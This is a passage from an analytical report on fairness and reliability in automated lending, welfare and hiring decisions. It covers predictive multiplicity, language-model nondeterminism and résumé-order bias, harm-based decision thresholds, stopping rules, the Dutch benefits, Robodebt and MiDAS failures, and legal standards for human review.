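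The two models could have disagreed about as many as 3,000 applicants if they had shared no errors. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) prove in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* that the share of cases on which a competing model differs from the original is at most twice the original's error rate plus the loss of accuracy that the developer tolerates. The limit is therefore lower when the original model is more accurate. The lender's system is wrong in 12.4% of cases, so with a tolerance of one percentage point the limit is 25.8% of applicants.

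Marx and colleagues measured disagreement among linear models with error rates within one percentage point of the best, using eight US datasets on reoffending and pretrial release. Depending on the dataset, at least one competing model would reverse the prediction for between 4% and 53% of people. In the COMPAS data on rearrest, the figure was 44%, and switching to one particular competitor would have changed 17% of the predictions.

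These are worst-case figures because the software searched for the models that disagreed most. When the researchers instead trained 1,100 models with a standard package, the two COMPAS figures fell to 10% and 7%. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) likewise concludes that multiplicity may be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests, because many different models can make largely the same predictions. The models Marx and colleagues studied were also wrong in 31% to 38% of cases, which left much more room for disagreement than the lender's system does.

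Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, came closer to what happens when a firm retrains a model. They trained 101 models on random resamples of the same data and calculated each person's "self-consistency", the probability that two of the models agree about that person:

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × (votes for) × (votes against) / (101 × 100)

If 101 models split 90 to 11 on a person, two of them picked at random agree about 80% of the time. If they split 51 to 50, two agree 49.5% of the time, no better than a coin toss. With random forests on the COMPAS data, this agreement rate was below 70% for about half of the people, and the prediction was effectively arbitrary for nearly a quarter. On an older income dataset, the rate was above 90% for most people. A lender therefore has to measure the arbitrariness of its own models and can't rely on a rate from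 a published study.

Findings on differences between groups also vary. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, Marx and colleagues found that competing models could reverse the predictions of 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which studied risk scores for rearrest, found the effect among 39% of African Americans, 49% of white people and 98% of Hispanic people. However, Cooper and colleagues rarely found systematic differences between groups.

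Part of the arbitrariness comes from luck in the training labels, such as whether a borderline borrower kept a job and repaid the loan. *Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) estimates how much a person's predicted probability would change if such labels had turned out differently, and finds that this change is often larger for certain groups.

Fairness corrections do not necessarily make decisions more consistent. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites research in which group fairness constraints made individual predictions more arbitrary. A search for a less discriminatory model reduces disparity by choosing among similarly accurate models, but more than one may remain. When Marx and colleagues also selected for a small gap in accuracy between racial groups, 102 competing models remained.

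### Whether arbitrariness wrongs anyone

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that one firm's arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. In their view, a lender's decision is arbitrary if the selection method serves the lender's own aims badly. A refused applicant who complains of this is complaining that the lender could have made more money, and the lender owes the applicant no duty to pursue profit efficiently. Creel and Hellman make exceptions, such as when an employer has announced its criteria and people have relied on them. Refusing someone because of race is also wrong, but not because it is arbitrary.

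This argument is about employers and lenders, which are largely free to choose their own criteria. It is much weaker for a welfare office that has to apply criteria set by law.

*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) takes the opposite view, though about the removal of online posts. It argues that a harmful error is no less severe because the same model corrected an error elsewhere, and that the "lottery" is unequal because arbitrary treatment is more likely for some groups. The first point is right, but it applies to every error, arbitrary or not. With multiplicity, the lender could also have found out with little effort that a case was disputed, so a lender that never checks is at least careless with the people concerned.

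Creel and Hellman object when many firms use the same arbitrary model, because it can exclude a person from a whole sector for no good reason. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one whether firms share a model or not. In their example, two firms each hire one of three candidates. If all rankings are equally likely, a given candidate is left out in 2 of 6 cases with a shared ranking and in 12 of 36 with separate rankings, which is one third either way. A single shared model may also make discrimination easier to detect. They concede that several models together can use more information than one.

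Their reply works better for hiring than for lending, because the number of loans isn't fixed the way the number of jobs is. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If they share a model, all five refuse the same 760 of the 7,600 creditworthy people in the example. If their errors are independent, practically nobody is refused by all five. But each lender also approves 20% of those who would not repay, so with independent errors, 67% of these people could get a loan by applying to all five, and default. Real lenders are between these two cases, since they use many of the same credit files.

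*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4 million real applications to 156 employers, all screened by models from the vendor pymetrics, which scores how applicants play online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, a higher share than if the decisions had been independent. Applicants could take the games only once in 330 days, so one bad session could affect their applications to multiple employers for most of a year.

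The researchers contrast this with an earlier experiment in which 108 large US firms appeared to respond to invented résumés independently of one another. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because the experimenters designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Bommasani and colleagues also did not test whether the games predict job performance. The study therefore shows that rejections cluster on the same people, but not how many were arbitrary.

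Using several models is not always an option. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) points out that some decisions, such as those about immigration, deliberately have only one decision maker. It also notes that models trained on the same faulty data can share that data's arbitrariness.

### Language models as decision makers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects each choice. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, which should make its answers repeatable, but in practice the same input often produces different answers.

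The AI company Thinking Machines explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* why a language model can give different outputs for the same input. Computers store the model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the rounding. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and its software changes the order of the additions to suit the batch size. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may then differ. An applicant's result can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

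Thinking Machines shows that running the same batch of requests twice gives identical results. The unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish is therefore not the main cause of inconsistent outputs, though it is a common explanation.

tianpan.co's *temperature zero is not determinism* (2026) reports the company's test of a large open model, Qwen3-235B. A thousand identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers, which first diverged at about the 103rd token. A one-word decision at the start would have been the same every time in that test. A decision at the end of several paragraphs of reasoning might not have been, so a lender should count changed decisions and not changed wording.

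Changes in the input can matter more than this. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, with 20 runs per résumé at temperature zero. They started with résumés that met all the requirements, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones, so they knew which version was stronger.

When the models compared two résumés, all four chose the stronger one significantly more often if it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose it less than half the time when it came first. With four résumés, the strongest was chosen most often when it came last. An employer that has these models compare applicants in order of arrival could therefore favour late applicants without knowing it.

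*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that language models are worst at identifying the better candidate when two résumés are similar, which is common in real hiring. Newer and larger models did better but still made mistakes. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tests separately whether a model ranks a known stronger candidate higher and whether its decision stays the same when a résumé's presentation changes but its evidence of competence does not. Both tests are necessary because a model that ranks clear cases correctly may still decide close ones differently when an applicant rewords a sentence.

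Suppliers also update models and server settings without notice, according to the software company Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, although some responses include an identifier meant to reveal such changes. For each of four models, Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff score, out of 100, that best matched the model's own yes-or-no recommendations. It was 53 and 56 for two of the models and 73 for the other two. If an employer kept a cutoff of 60 while its supplier switched models, different applicants could get interviews.

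### Remedies and their costs

**Fixed versions** prevent unannounced changes. The lender can require its supplier to keep a named version available and to give notice before withdrawing it. Punzi and colleagues list version control and regression tests after model changes as evidence that a provider has dealt with faults from outside suppliers. However, a lender that stays on a fixed version misses improvements and will eventually have to switch versions. Running an openly available model on its own servers gives the lender more control but requires hardware and specialists.

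When the lender retrains its own model, it should allow some decisions to change, because some changes correct errors. Suppose retraining raises accuracy from 87.6% to 88.6%, which means 100 more correct decisions in every 10,000. If 900 of those 10,000 decisions change, 500 changes correct an error and 400 introduce one. A version with the same accuracy that changed only 200 decisions would correct 150 errors and introduce 50. The lender can count all the changed decisions before release, but it can tell which ones are improvements only for applicants whose repayment outcome it knows.

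**Deterministic inference** removes the variation between runs by making the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Morph reports that this produced 1,000 identical results in the Thinking Machines experiments. It is slower, because the server can no longer use the fastest method for every batch, and a change of hardware or software may still alter the answers. It also doesn't stop the order of résumés from affecting the answers. To address that, an employer can run each comparison in both orders and accept only matching answers, which doubles the computation, or score each résumé separately.

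**Averaging** many models makes the decision depend less on chance in one training run. It helps little when the vote is 51 to 50, because another set of models might reverse the result. Cooper and colleagues therefore combine averaging with **abstaining**, where the system makes no decision unless enough models agree. With their minimum self-consistency of 75%, at least 87 of the 101 models must agree.

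On the older income dataset, this system was wrong in 8% of the cases it decided, compared with 17% for an average single model. Its error rate would have been close to 40% in the cases it left undecided. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) also found that averaging with abstention improved accuracy and reduced conflicting predictions in medicine.

The undecided cases still need a decision. In the COMPAS data, almost half the people would have fallen below the minimum. If the lender's system abstained on 10% of applications, staff would have 1,000 extra cases a quarter, or 500 hours of work at half an hour each. Staff might also be less consistent than the models, as regulators alleged of Earnest's employees. Cooper and colleagues instead propose averaging twice before deciding whether to abstain, which leaves fewer cases undecided but produces more errors. Marx and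 colleagues suggest considering the favourable decision in disputed cases, which would mean more defaults for a lender.

**Structured extraction followed by explicit rules** limits a language model to tasks such as reading bank statements and filling in fields like monthly income. A fixed formula then makes the decision. Staff can check each field against the document, and the applicant can correct it. But the formula is only as good as the extracted facts. When Roy and colleagues asked four models to mark individual qualifications as present or absent, all four reliably noticed added qualifications, but they caught between 26% and 87% of missing required ones. A strict rule that relied on such extractions would admit many people who do not meet it.

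**Replay** means running logged decisions again to see whether the system still gives the same results. The lender needs the original inputs, including the credit file as it was that day, and the exact model, code, settings and threshold. For a language model it also needs the full instructions and the software version. Keeping all this takes storage and requires the lender to hold personal data for longer. Replay can fail even with a system designed to be repeatable. Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to re-evaluate 1,000 past applicants and got results for only 939, because the company had changed its infrastructure. A lender should therefore replay a sample every month, while it can still restore whatever is missing.

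### Consistent and still unfair

None of these remedies makes a decision right. A lender that refuses everyone satisfies Dwork and colleagues' bound, whatever distance measure is used, because every applicant gets the same outcome. Creel and Hellman observe that if a system misjudges one person, treating like cases alike requires it to misjudge every similar person too.

In Roy and colleagues' experiment, the model MiniMax-M3 assessed résumés for a software engineering job. It gave an average score of 72.0 to a résumé that met the requirements and 59.5 to the version without three required qualifications. But when asked for a yes-or-no recommendation, it shortlisted both versions in every run, so its recommendations would have scored perfectly on a repeatability test.

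Agreement between models can mislead in the same way. If the lender trains 101 models on the records that wrongly count late payers as non-repayers, they may all vote to refuse a late payer who would repay, and the system will not abstain because the votes agree. Consistency still makes such a fault easier to repair, because the lender can run past applications through a corrected system and identify the people it wrongly refused.

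## Preventing harm: error costs, limits and stopping rules

Even when a lender identifies the people it wrongly refused, it cannot undo the harm they have already suffered, such as having to take an expensive loan from another company. Avoiding harm therefore needs its own requirements, which limit damage in advance and stop it while it is still small.

### Who can be hurt, and how badly

The first step is to list the possible harms. A welfare office needs a longer list than the lender, because it can demand money as well as refuse it.

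| Harm | Who suffers it | Severity | Reversible? | How the organisation finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a loan to someone who would repay | Applicant | Depends on the purpose of the loan | Partly, if the correction comes quickly | Usually it doesn't |
| Granting a loan the borrower cannot repay | Borrower and household | High | Slowly | Missed payments |
| Paying a benefit late | Claimant | Low for a few days, high once rent is due | The money, but not an eviction | Only by recording waiting times |
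| Investigating an honest claimant | Claimant and family | From a letter to a home visit | No | Only by recording checks that find nothing |
| Demanding a debt that nobody owes | Claimant and family | High | The money, but not a lost home | Objections, which many people never make |
| Labelling someone a fraudster | Claimant | High | Hardly, once other bodies have the label | Rarely |

Organisations easily overlook the burden of being investigated. If they count only wrong final decisions, they record no harm when an intrusive home visit finds nothing. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to select welfare recipients for checks. Some checks involved only documents, but in others investigators reportedly went through people's laundry and counted their toothbrushes.

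### Harm compared with what?

To count harm, an organisation has to say what would otherwise have happened. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare an action with a default action, such as giving no treatment:

harm = expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

U measures how well off the person is. The maximum prevents one person's gain from cancelling another's loss. In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive, but the first harms nobody, while the second kills people who would have survived without it, amounting to 10% of all patients.

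The same thing can happen when the lender replaces its staff with a model. Suppose staff would refuse 900 creditworthy applicants and the model 760, including 500 whom both would refuse. An error rate shows only that the model makes 140 fewer such errors. But switching to the model benefits the 400 people whom only the staff would refuse and harms the 260 whom only the model would refuse. Richens and colleagues let the decision-maker give harm extra weight. If the lender counts a harm as more than about 1.5 times as important as an equal benefit (400 / 260), it should keep its staff or improve the model.

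*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. Under this definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and an alternative would have led to a better one. The two definitions give different results when a doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm under the default-action definition. Under the wellbeing definition, the doctor harmed the patient, who ended up below the default level.

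The choice of baseline matters when a welfare office wrongly stops a payment while following its own procedure. If the office treats that procedure as the default action and measures harm against it, the stopped payment doesn't count as harm. The better baseline for a public benefit is what the claimant was entitled to. A loan applicant has no such entitlement, so the lender should write down its baseline and expect people to dispute it.

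The result of a harm assessment also depends on which alternatives it considers. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a fence to avoid a worse crash, injuring the driver. The manufacturer considers only the fence and the crash, while the driver says the car should have alerted him. Likewise, an office that compares stopping a benefit only with ignoring possible fraud has left out the option of phoning the claimant.

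### Deriving a threshold from the costs of error

Suppose the probability that a claimant has committed fraud is p. A justified investigation brings a gain b, and a wrongful one does harm h. The expected gain is p × b and the expected harm is (1 − p) × h, so the office should investigate only if

p × b > (1 − p) × h, or p > h / (h + b)

If h is three times b, the threshold is 0.75. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a general version, adapted from earlier work. This version assigns a cost to each of the four combinations of decision and outcome, and it reduces to the same formula.

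Each action needs its own threshold. An unnecessary request for a payslip might do a quarter as much harm as a justified one does good, which gives a threshold of 0.20. If wrongly stopping a benefit does nine times as much harm as rightly stopping one does good, the threshold is 0.90. The scores also have to be calibrated, because the formula treats them as probabilities.

Rotterdam instead ranked all recipients and referred the top 10%, whatever their probability of fraud. According to internal documents that Lighthouse Reports obtained, the model was only 50% better than random selection. If that means the selected people were 1.5 times as likely as randomly selected recipients to have broken the rules, their average probability of having done so would reach 0.75 only if half of all recipients had broken the rules.

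The lender's approval threshold of 0.70 fits the formula if a default costs it 2.33 times what it earns on a repaid loan (0.70 / 0.30). But this calculation includes only the lender's money. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the applicant as much as the lender earns on a repaid loan, and a default costs the borrower the same amount. The threshold then falls to 0.625, and the applicant with a score of 0.68 gets the loan.

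### Why rare outcomes produce so many false alarms

Suppose 3% of 10,000 claimants commit fraud, and a model detects 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of innocent people:

- 300 × 0.80 = 240 guilty people flagged
- 9,700 × 0.05 = 485 innocent people flagged

The model classifies 94.6% of claimants correctly, but 485 of the 725 people it flags (67%) are innocent. If h is three times b, investigating everyone it flags does 1,455b of harm for a gain of 240b. To make 75% of the flags correct while still detecting 240 cases, the office would have to cut false alarms from 485 to 80, lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.8%.

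The burden grows if the office runs the model every year. If false alarms are independent from one year to the next, an innocent person has a 40% chance of at least one in ten years. In practice a model tends to flag the same people again, so fewer innocent people would be flagged, but those people would be flagged repeatedly.

### Who may set h

The value of h is largely a judgement about how much other people's suffering counts, although the formula makes it look like a measurement, and outsiders seem to judge it badly. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and UK, who chose between a slow human decision on a benefit and a faster AI decision with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than others to accept the AI. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would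 trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. An official who sets h by imagining the claimant's view will therefore probably set it too low.

An organisation that profits from its findings should not set h alone either. In 2013 the Dutch benefits office received €25 million for extra fraud checks on condition that it recoup the sum every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. The House of Representatives' inquiry report *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) found that such arrangements gave officials an incentive to look for fraud even where none existed.

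Claimants should not choose h alone, because they do not bear the full cost of undetected fraud. For a public benefit, an elected council could choose it after hearing from recipients and seeing how many wrongful and missed cases would result. The council should also set absolute limits for the gravest harms, such as a ban on evicting anyone over a disputed debt, because an average can hide a few catastrophic harms among many minor ones.

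### Limiting the harm in a single case

Several design features keep errors small even if the model does not improve. One is abstention. The system should decline to decide when its models disagree, an input is missing, two data sources conflict, or a case differs greatly from the training data. Staff then need enough time for these cases, or they will copy whatever the software suggests.

The office can also forbid automatic adverse action. Software may approve a claim or suggest a check, but it may not refuse, stop or reclaim a payment. The lender could apply the same rule by approving loans automatically and having a person decide every proposed refusal. That person would have 2,680 cases to decide each quarter. At half an hour each, they would take 1,340 hours, so the lender would need about three full-time employees for the work.

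When someone has to act, they should take reversible steps first. The office asks for a document, phones the claimant if none arrives, and considers a visit only after that. Payments continue throughout, and nobody collects a debt while it is in dispute. This lets some fraud continue for a few more weeks, a cost the office can estimate and include in b.

### Shadow operation, staged release and stopping rules

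Before releasing a new model, the lender can run it in shadow mode, where it scores real applications but staff decide them without seeing the scores. This shows where the model and staff disagree, including which applicants staff approve and the model would refuse. It does not show how staff behave once they see the scores, or whether refusals discourage people from applying again.

The lender then releases the model in stages. Suppose a software fault makes it refuse 30% of creditworthy applicants. At full scale, the model would refuse 2,280 of them in a quarter, compared with 114 if it handled only a random 5% of applications at first. Each stage should last long enough for errors to become visible, which is difficult when repayment takes a year.

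Performance can also get worse without any change to the software. If fraud among the 10,000 claimants falls from 3% to 1% and the model's error rates stay the same, it flags 80 guilty and 495 innocent people. Only 14% of the flags are correct, down from 33%. Monitoring for this drift means tracking the inputs, the share of people flagged and the results of checks.

Monitoring prevents harm only if someone acts on the results, so the lender needs a stopping rule. Suppose experienced staff recheck a random 200 refusals a month and normally overturn 5%, or ten. The lender will suspend the model if they overturn 20 or more in a month. If the true rate is still 5%, this happens by chance about once in 375 months. If the true rate doubles to 10%, the rule has a 53% chance of stopping the model in the first month and about a 90% chance within three. A lower limit would catch faults sooner but cause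 more false stops. The lender should choose the limit before release, because managers with targets to meet are likely to find reasons to wait another month.

Stopping the model also requires a fallback. If the lender has dismissed its underwriters, nobody can take over from the model, so managers are likely to keep it running even when it is faulty. The lender can test its fallback by having staff handle a full day's applications without the model.

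### No group worse off

Limits on total harm can still leave one group worse off. Ustun, Liu and Parkes proposed in 2019 that if a model uses group membership, no group should do worse than under a model that ignores it. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, turn this into a test that requires training only one extra model:

error for group g with the group-aware model ≤ error for group g with the generic model

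They add a second condition, that no group would get better predictions by claiming to belong to another.

In data on 1,152 people screened for sleep apnoea, adding sex and age to a model reduced the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%. But the error rate rose from 19.3% to 21.9% among women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% among men under 30. These increases amount to about three more errors among the women and one more among the men, so a tester needs more cases before drawing conclusions about such small groups. The researchers report that the effects also appear in separate test data.

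The obvious remedy is to use the generic model for any group that would otherwise do worse. Training a separate model for each group is less reliable. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) reports that separate models by sex or age did not beat the common model on one medical image dataset.

The lender keeps group membership out of its model, so it has to adapt the test. It can require that no new model refuse a larger share of creditworthy applicants in any group than the model it replaces. This also prevents the lender from making groups equal by treating some of them worse. Overall error is the wrong measure because it falls when the model approves fewer bad risks, even if no more creditworthy applicants get loans.

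### When a fairness rule does harm later

A decision rule that looks fair can later leave a group worse off. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled this with US credit scores from 2003. They assumed that a borrower's score rises 75 points after repaying a loan and drops 150 after defaulting, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan lends only when that chance is above 80%, so its loans raise scores on average. In the model, requiring equal approval rates across groups made this bank approve so many Black applicants that their group's average score fell. When a default cost the bank ten times what it earned on a repaid loan, none of the fairness rules they tested lowered the group's average score.

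Under the same assumptions, the lender's 1,080 good loans and 160 bad ones in group B raise that group's average score by 28.5 points. If a rule required the lender to match group A's approval rate, defaults in group B would at least double, to 320 or more, as calculated earlier. The group's average score would still rise, but by 21 points at most.

Newer studies suggest the opposite under different conditions. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a fairer policy can eventually also cost the lender less, if lending to disadvantaged people at its break-even point makes them less costly to the lender than refusing them would. They also warn that when a lender measures its losses by prediction errors, its results can improve because applicants have become less creditworthy.

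Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, challenge the measure the lender chose. In their simulation, a policy trained for equal opportunity never lent to 15% to 26% of each group, and women gradually stopped applying. Policies trained to equalise wealth served nearly everyone, and one kept two thirds of the maximum profit. However, the simulated borrowers lose no wealth when they default, which favours generous lending, whereas Liu and colleagues' 150-point penalty counts against it.

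The policy that helps therefore depends on how a default affects real borrowers, which the lender can investigate. For each group, it could compare borrowers' arrears and credit scores before the loan with those two years later. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) shows how developers can make such a measure a condition that a model must satisfy. The lender should also track who stops applying, because no error rate includes them.

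### Three systems that nobody stopped in time

In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their childcare benefits. A risk model that used nationality selected some applications, but only for manual checks. Officials' own actions caused most of the damage described in the House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). The inquiry's remit excluded risk profiles based on nationality, so the report does not establish how much the model contributed.

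When officials suspected fraud at a childcare provider, they stopped payments to whole groups of parents before investigating anyone individually. A missing signature could cost a family a full year's benefit. Parents whom officials accused of malice or gross negligence had to repay in 24 instalments, and risked losing their car or home if they could not. In 2004 the Council of State had recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases, but the cabinet rejected it, in effect because the benefits office was supposed to handle cases mechanically.

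Officials spoke of an "80% wrong/20% correct" approach, but no data supported these figures. Even a true probability of 0.80 would have justified only an investigation, for which the threshold is 0.75, and not stopping payments, which is far more harmful. The approach lacked individual checks before adverse action, reversible steps and a stopping rule. In 2015 senior officials listed the effect on the innocent 20% as a matter to raise with politicians, but the item stayed on their list for a long time and then disappeared. The practice of reclaiming whole years ended only in late 2019.

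Repairing the harm has been slow and inaccurate. According to a newspaper investigation cited in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated were not victims. Officials had not used the office's records of warning letters. The ministry says it cannot establish the number without reassessing every file. In September, Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that one foundation was handling about 300 claims a month but needed to reach 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027.

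Compensation cannot make up for some losses. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families. That figure does not show how many removals the debts caused.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the fortnightly income the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year and claimed benefits in the other half appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and been overpaid. If the person did not produce old payslips, the government could demand repayment.

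Australia's Robodebt scheme mainly lacked a way to abstain when the data could not support a decision. It relied on annual income totals, which cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the legislation. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

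Michigan's unemployment agency let its software, MiDAS, make findings of fraud without human involvement between 2013 and 2015. Penalties could reach four times the alleged overpayment. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automatic findings and concluded that about 93% were wrong. If the agency had first run MiDAS in shadow operation, with staff checking 20 random findings by hand before it sent any letters, they could have expected to find about 19 errors.

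### Whether to build the system at all

Critics argue that some systems are unacceptable whatever safeguards they have. Human rights groups object that predictive screening puts people under suspicion when they have done nothing suspicious. In Rotterdam, financial trouble and poor Dutch raised a person's fraud risk score, so the model treated some of the reasons people need welfare as signs of fraud. The city suspended the model after finding bias that it could not remove, and Amsterdam later stopped its own pilot.

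The usual reply is that the existing process does harm too. The Dutch scandal supports this, since officials did most of the damage by following a policy. An office without a model still has to choose whom to check. If it picked 725 of the 10,000 claimants at random, it would find about 22 cases of fraud and investigate 703 innocent people. With the model, it would find 240 cases and investigate 485 innocent people.

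This is a good argument against random checks on that scale, but it gives little support for using the model, because both methods do more harm than good when h is three times b. Like the manufacturer of the self-driving car, the office has left out other options, such as investigating far fewer people or simplifying the form that causes honest mistakes. The comparison also doesn't account for the fact that a faulty rule affects everyone in the database, while a prejudiced caseworker affects only one caseload.

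An office should therefore compare a proposed system with the best realistic alternative as well as with its present practice. If hardly anyone's calibrated probability of fraud exceeds h / (h + b), the system would not be useful. The case against building it is also strong if its errors would be irreversible and go unnoticed, because unnoticed harm can't trigger a stopping rule.

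## Human review, explanation and appeal

Two of the lender's employees can still protect an applicant from a wrong score. One checks the refusals that the system proposes, and the other decides the case again if the applicant appeals. Almost every law on automated decisions relies on such reviewers, but in experiments they tend to follow the software even when it discriminates. And appeals help only applicants who know enough about a refusal to dispute it.

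### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then state their view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Under 2018 guidelines from EU data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding an employee who only clicks "confirm". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

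In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had supplied a score for an applicant whom a lender then refused, and it argued that only the lender had made a decision. Under that reading, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how the score was calculated and the bureau would not have had to explain it. The court did not specify how often a lender must depart from a score before it stops drawing strongly on it.

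Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand, override and stop it, whether or not a person makes the final decision. They must also be able to stay aware of **automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

In California, human involvement can take a system outside the state's rules. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) sets out the three-part test. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, analyse it alongside any other relevant information, and have the power to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses therefore have a strong incentive to say that their reviewers meet the test. One commenter asked how regulators would evaluate human involvement in practice, especially at firms with few staff. In its reply, the California Privacy Protection Agency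 defended its definition as aimed at a higher-risk use of the technology.

Human involvement matters at two points under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The law's duties apply only if the software "materially influences" a decision. After a refusal, the applicant can ask for "meaningful human review" to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, understand the system's limits and main factors, and not "default to the system output". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists the same elements in its summary of the signed law.

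The state attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November. Their main presumption, quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), is that a score, rank or recommendation influenced a decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person deciding independently analysed substantial other information and had enough time, authority and expertise. In one example, the presumption applies to a hiring manager who studies work samples and interviews every candidate but also sees their AI scores, though the manager can probably rebut it. A manager who simply hires the top name on the list cannot rebut it. The rules are not yet final, and a court order has suspended enforcement while the company xAI challenges the law.

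| Law | What counts as human involvement | Effect of genuine involvement |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone with authority and competence really decides, without drawing strongly on a score | The decision is outside Article 22 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers can understand, override and stop the system | None on coverage; the duty applies anyway |
| California | The reviewer understands the output, analyses other information and can change the decision | The system is outside the rules |
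| Colorado | The decider independently analysed other information, with time, authority and expertise | It helps rebut the presumption of influence |

Business groups object to the presumption. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that the October draft "penalizes accuracy" because it covered trained reviewers who reached the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds. Crenshaw is right that agreement does not prove copying. But the presumption determines only whether the duties of notice and review apply, not whether the decision was wrong, and a careful employer would want the evidence needed to rebut it anyway. The Chamber had itself asked for objective indicators of meaningful involvement in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT*.

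The statute requires a trained reviewer with the authority to override, who must consider primary evidence and not default to the output. Crenshaw also says that it requires only the training and authority, which leaves out the duties that make a review more than a formality.

Consumer groups have the opposite complaint. The privacy organisation EPIC and two other groups told the state that many of the draft rules would let companies continue to avoid responsibility. An example in the August draft by the Colorado Department of Law (2026), since superseded, shows how little a review might involve. After a shop refuses a customer a credit card, the reviewer checks that the software worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the cutoff, then ends the review without examining the customer's circumstances.

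### What reviewers do with a recommendation

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment on human oversight with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one programmed to be fair.

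The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic one. The fair system itself made decisions less biased by gender, though participants' own biases still affected them. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. The interviews also showed a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation.

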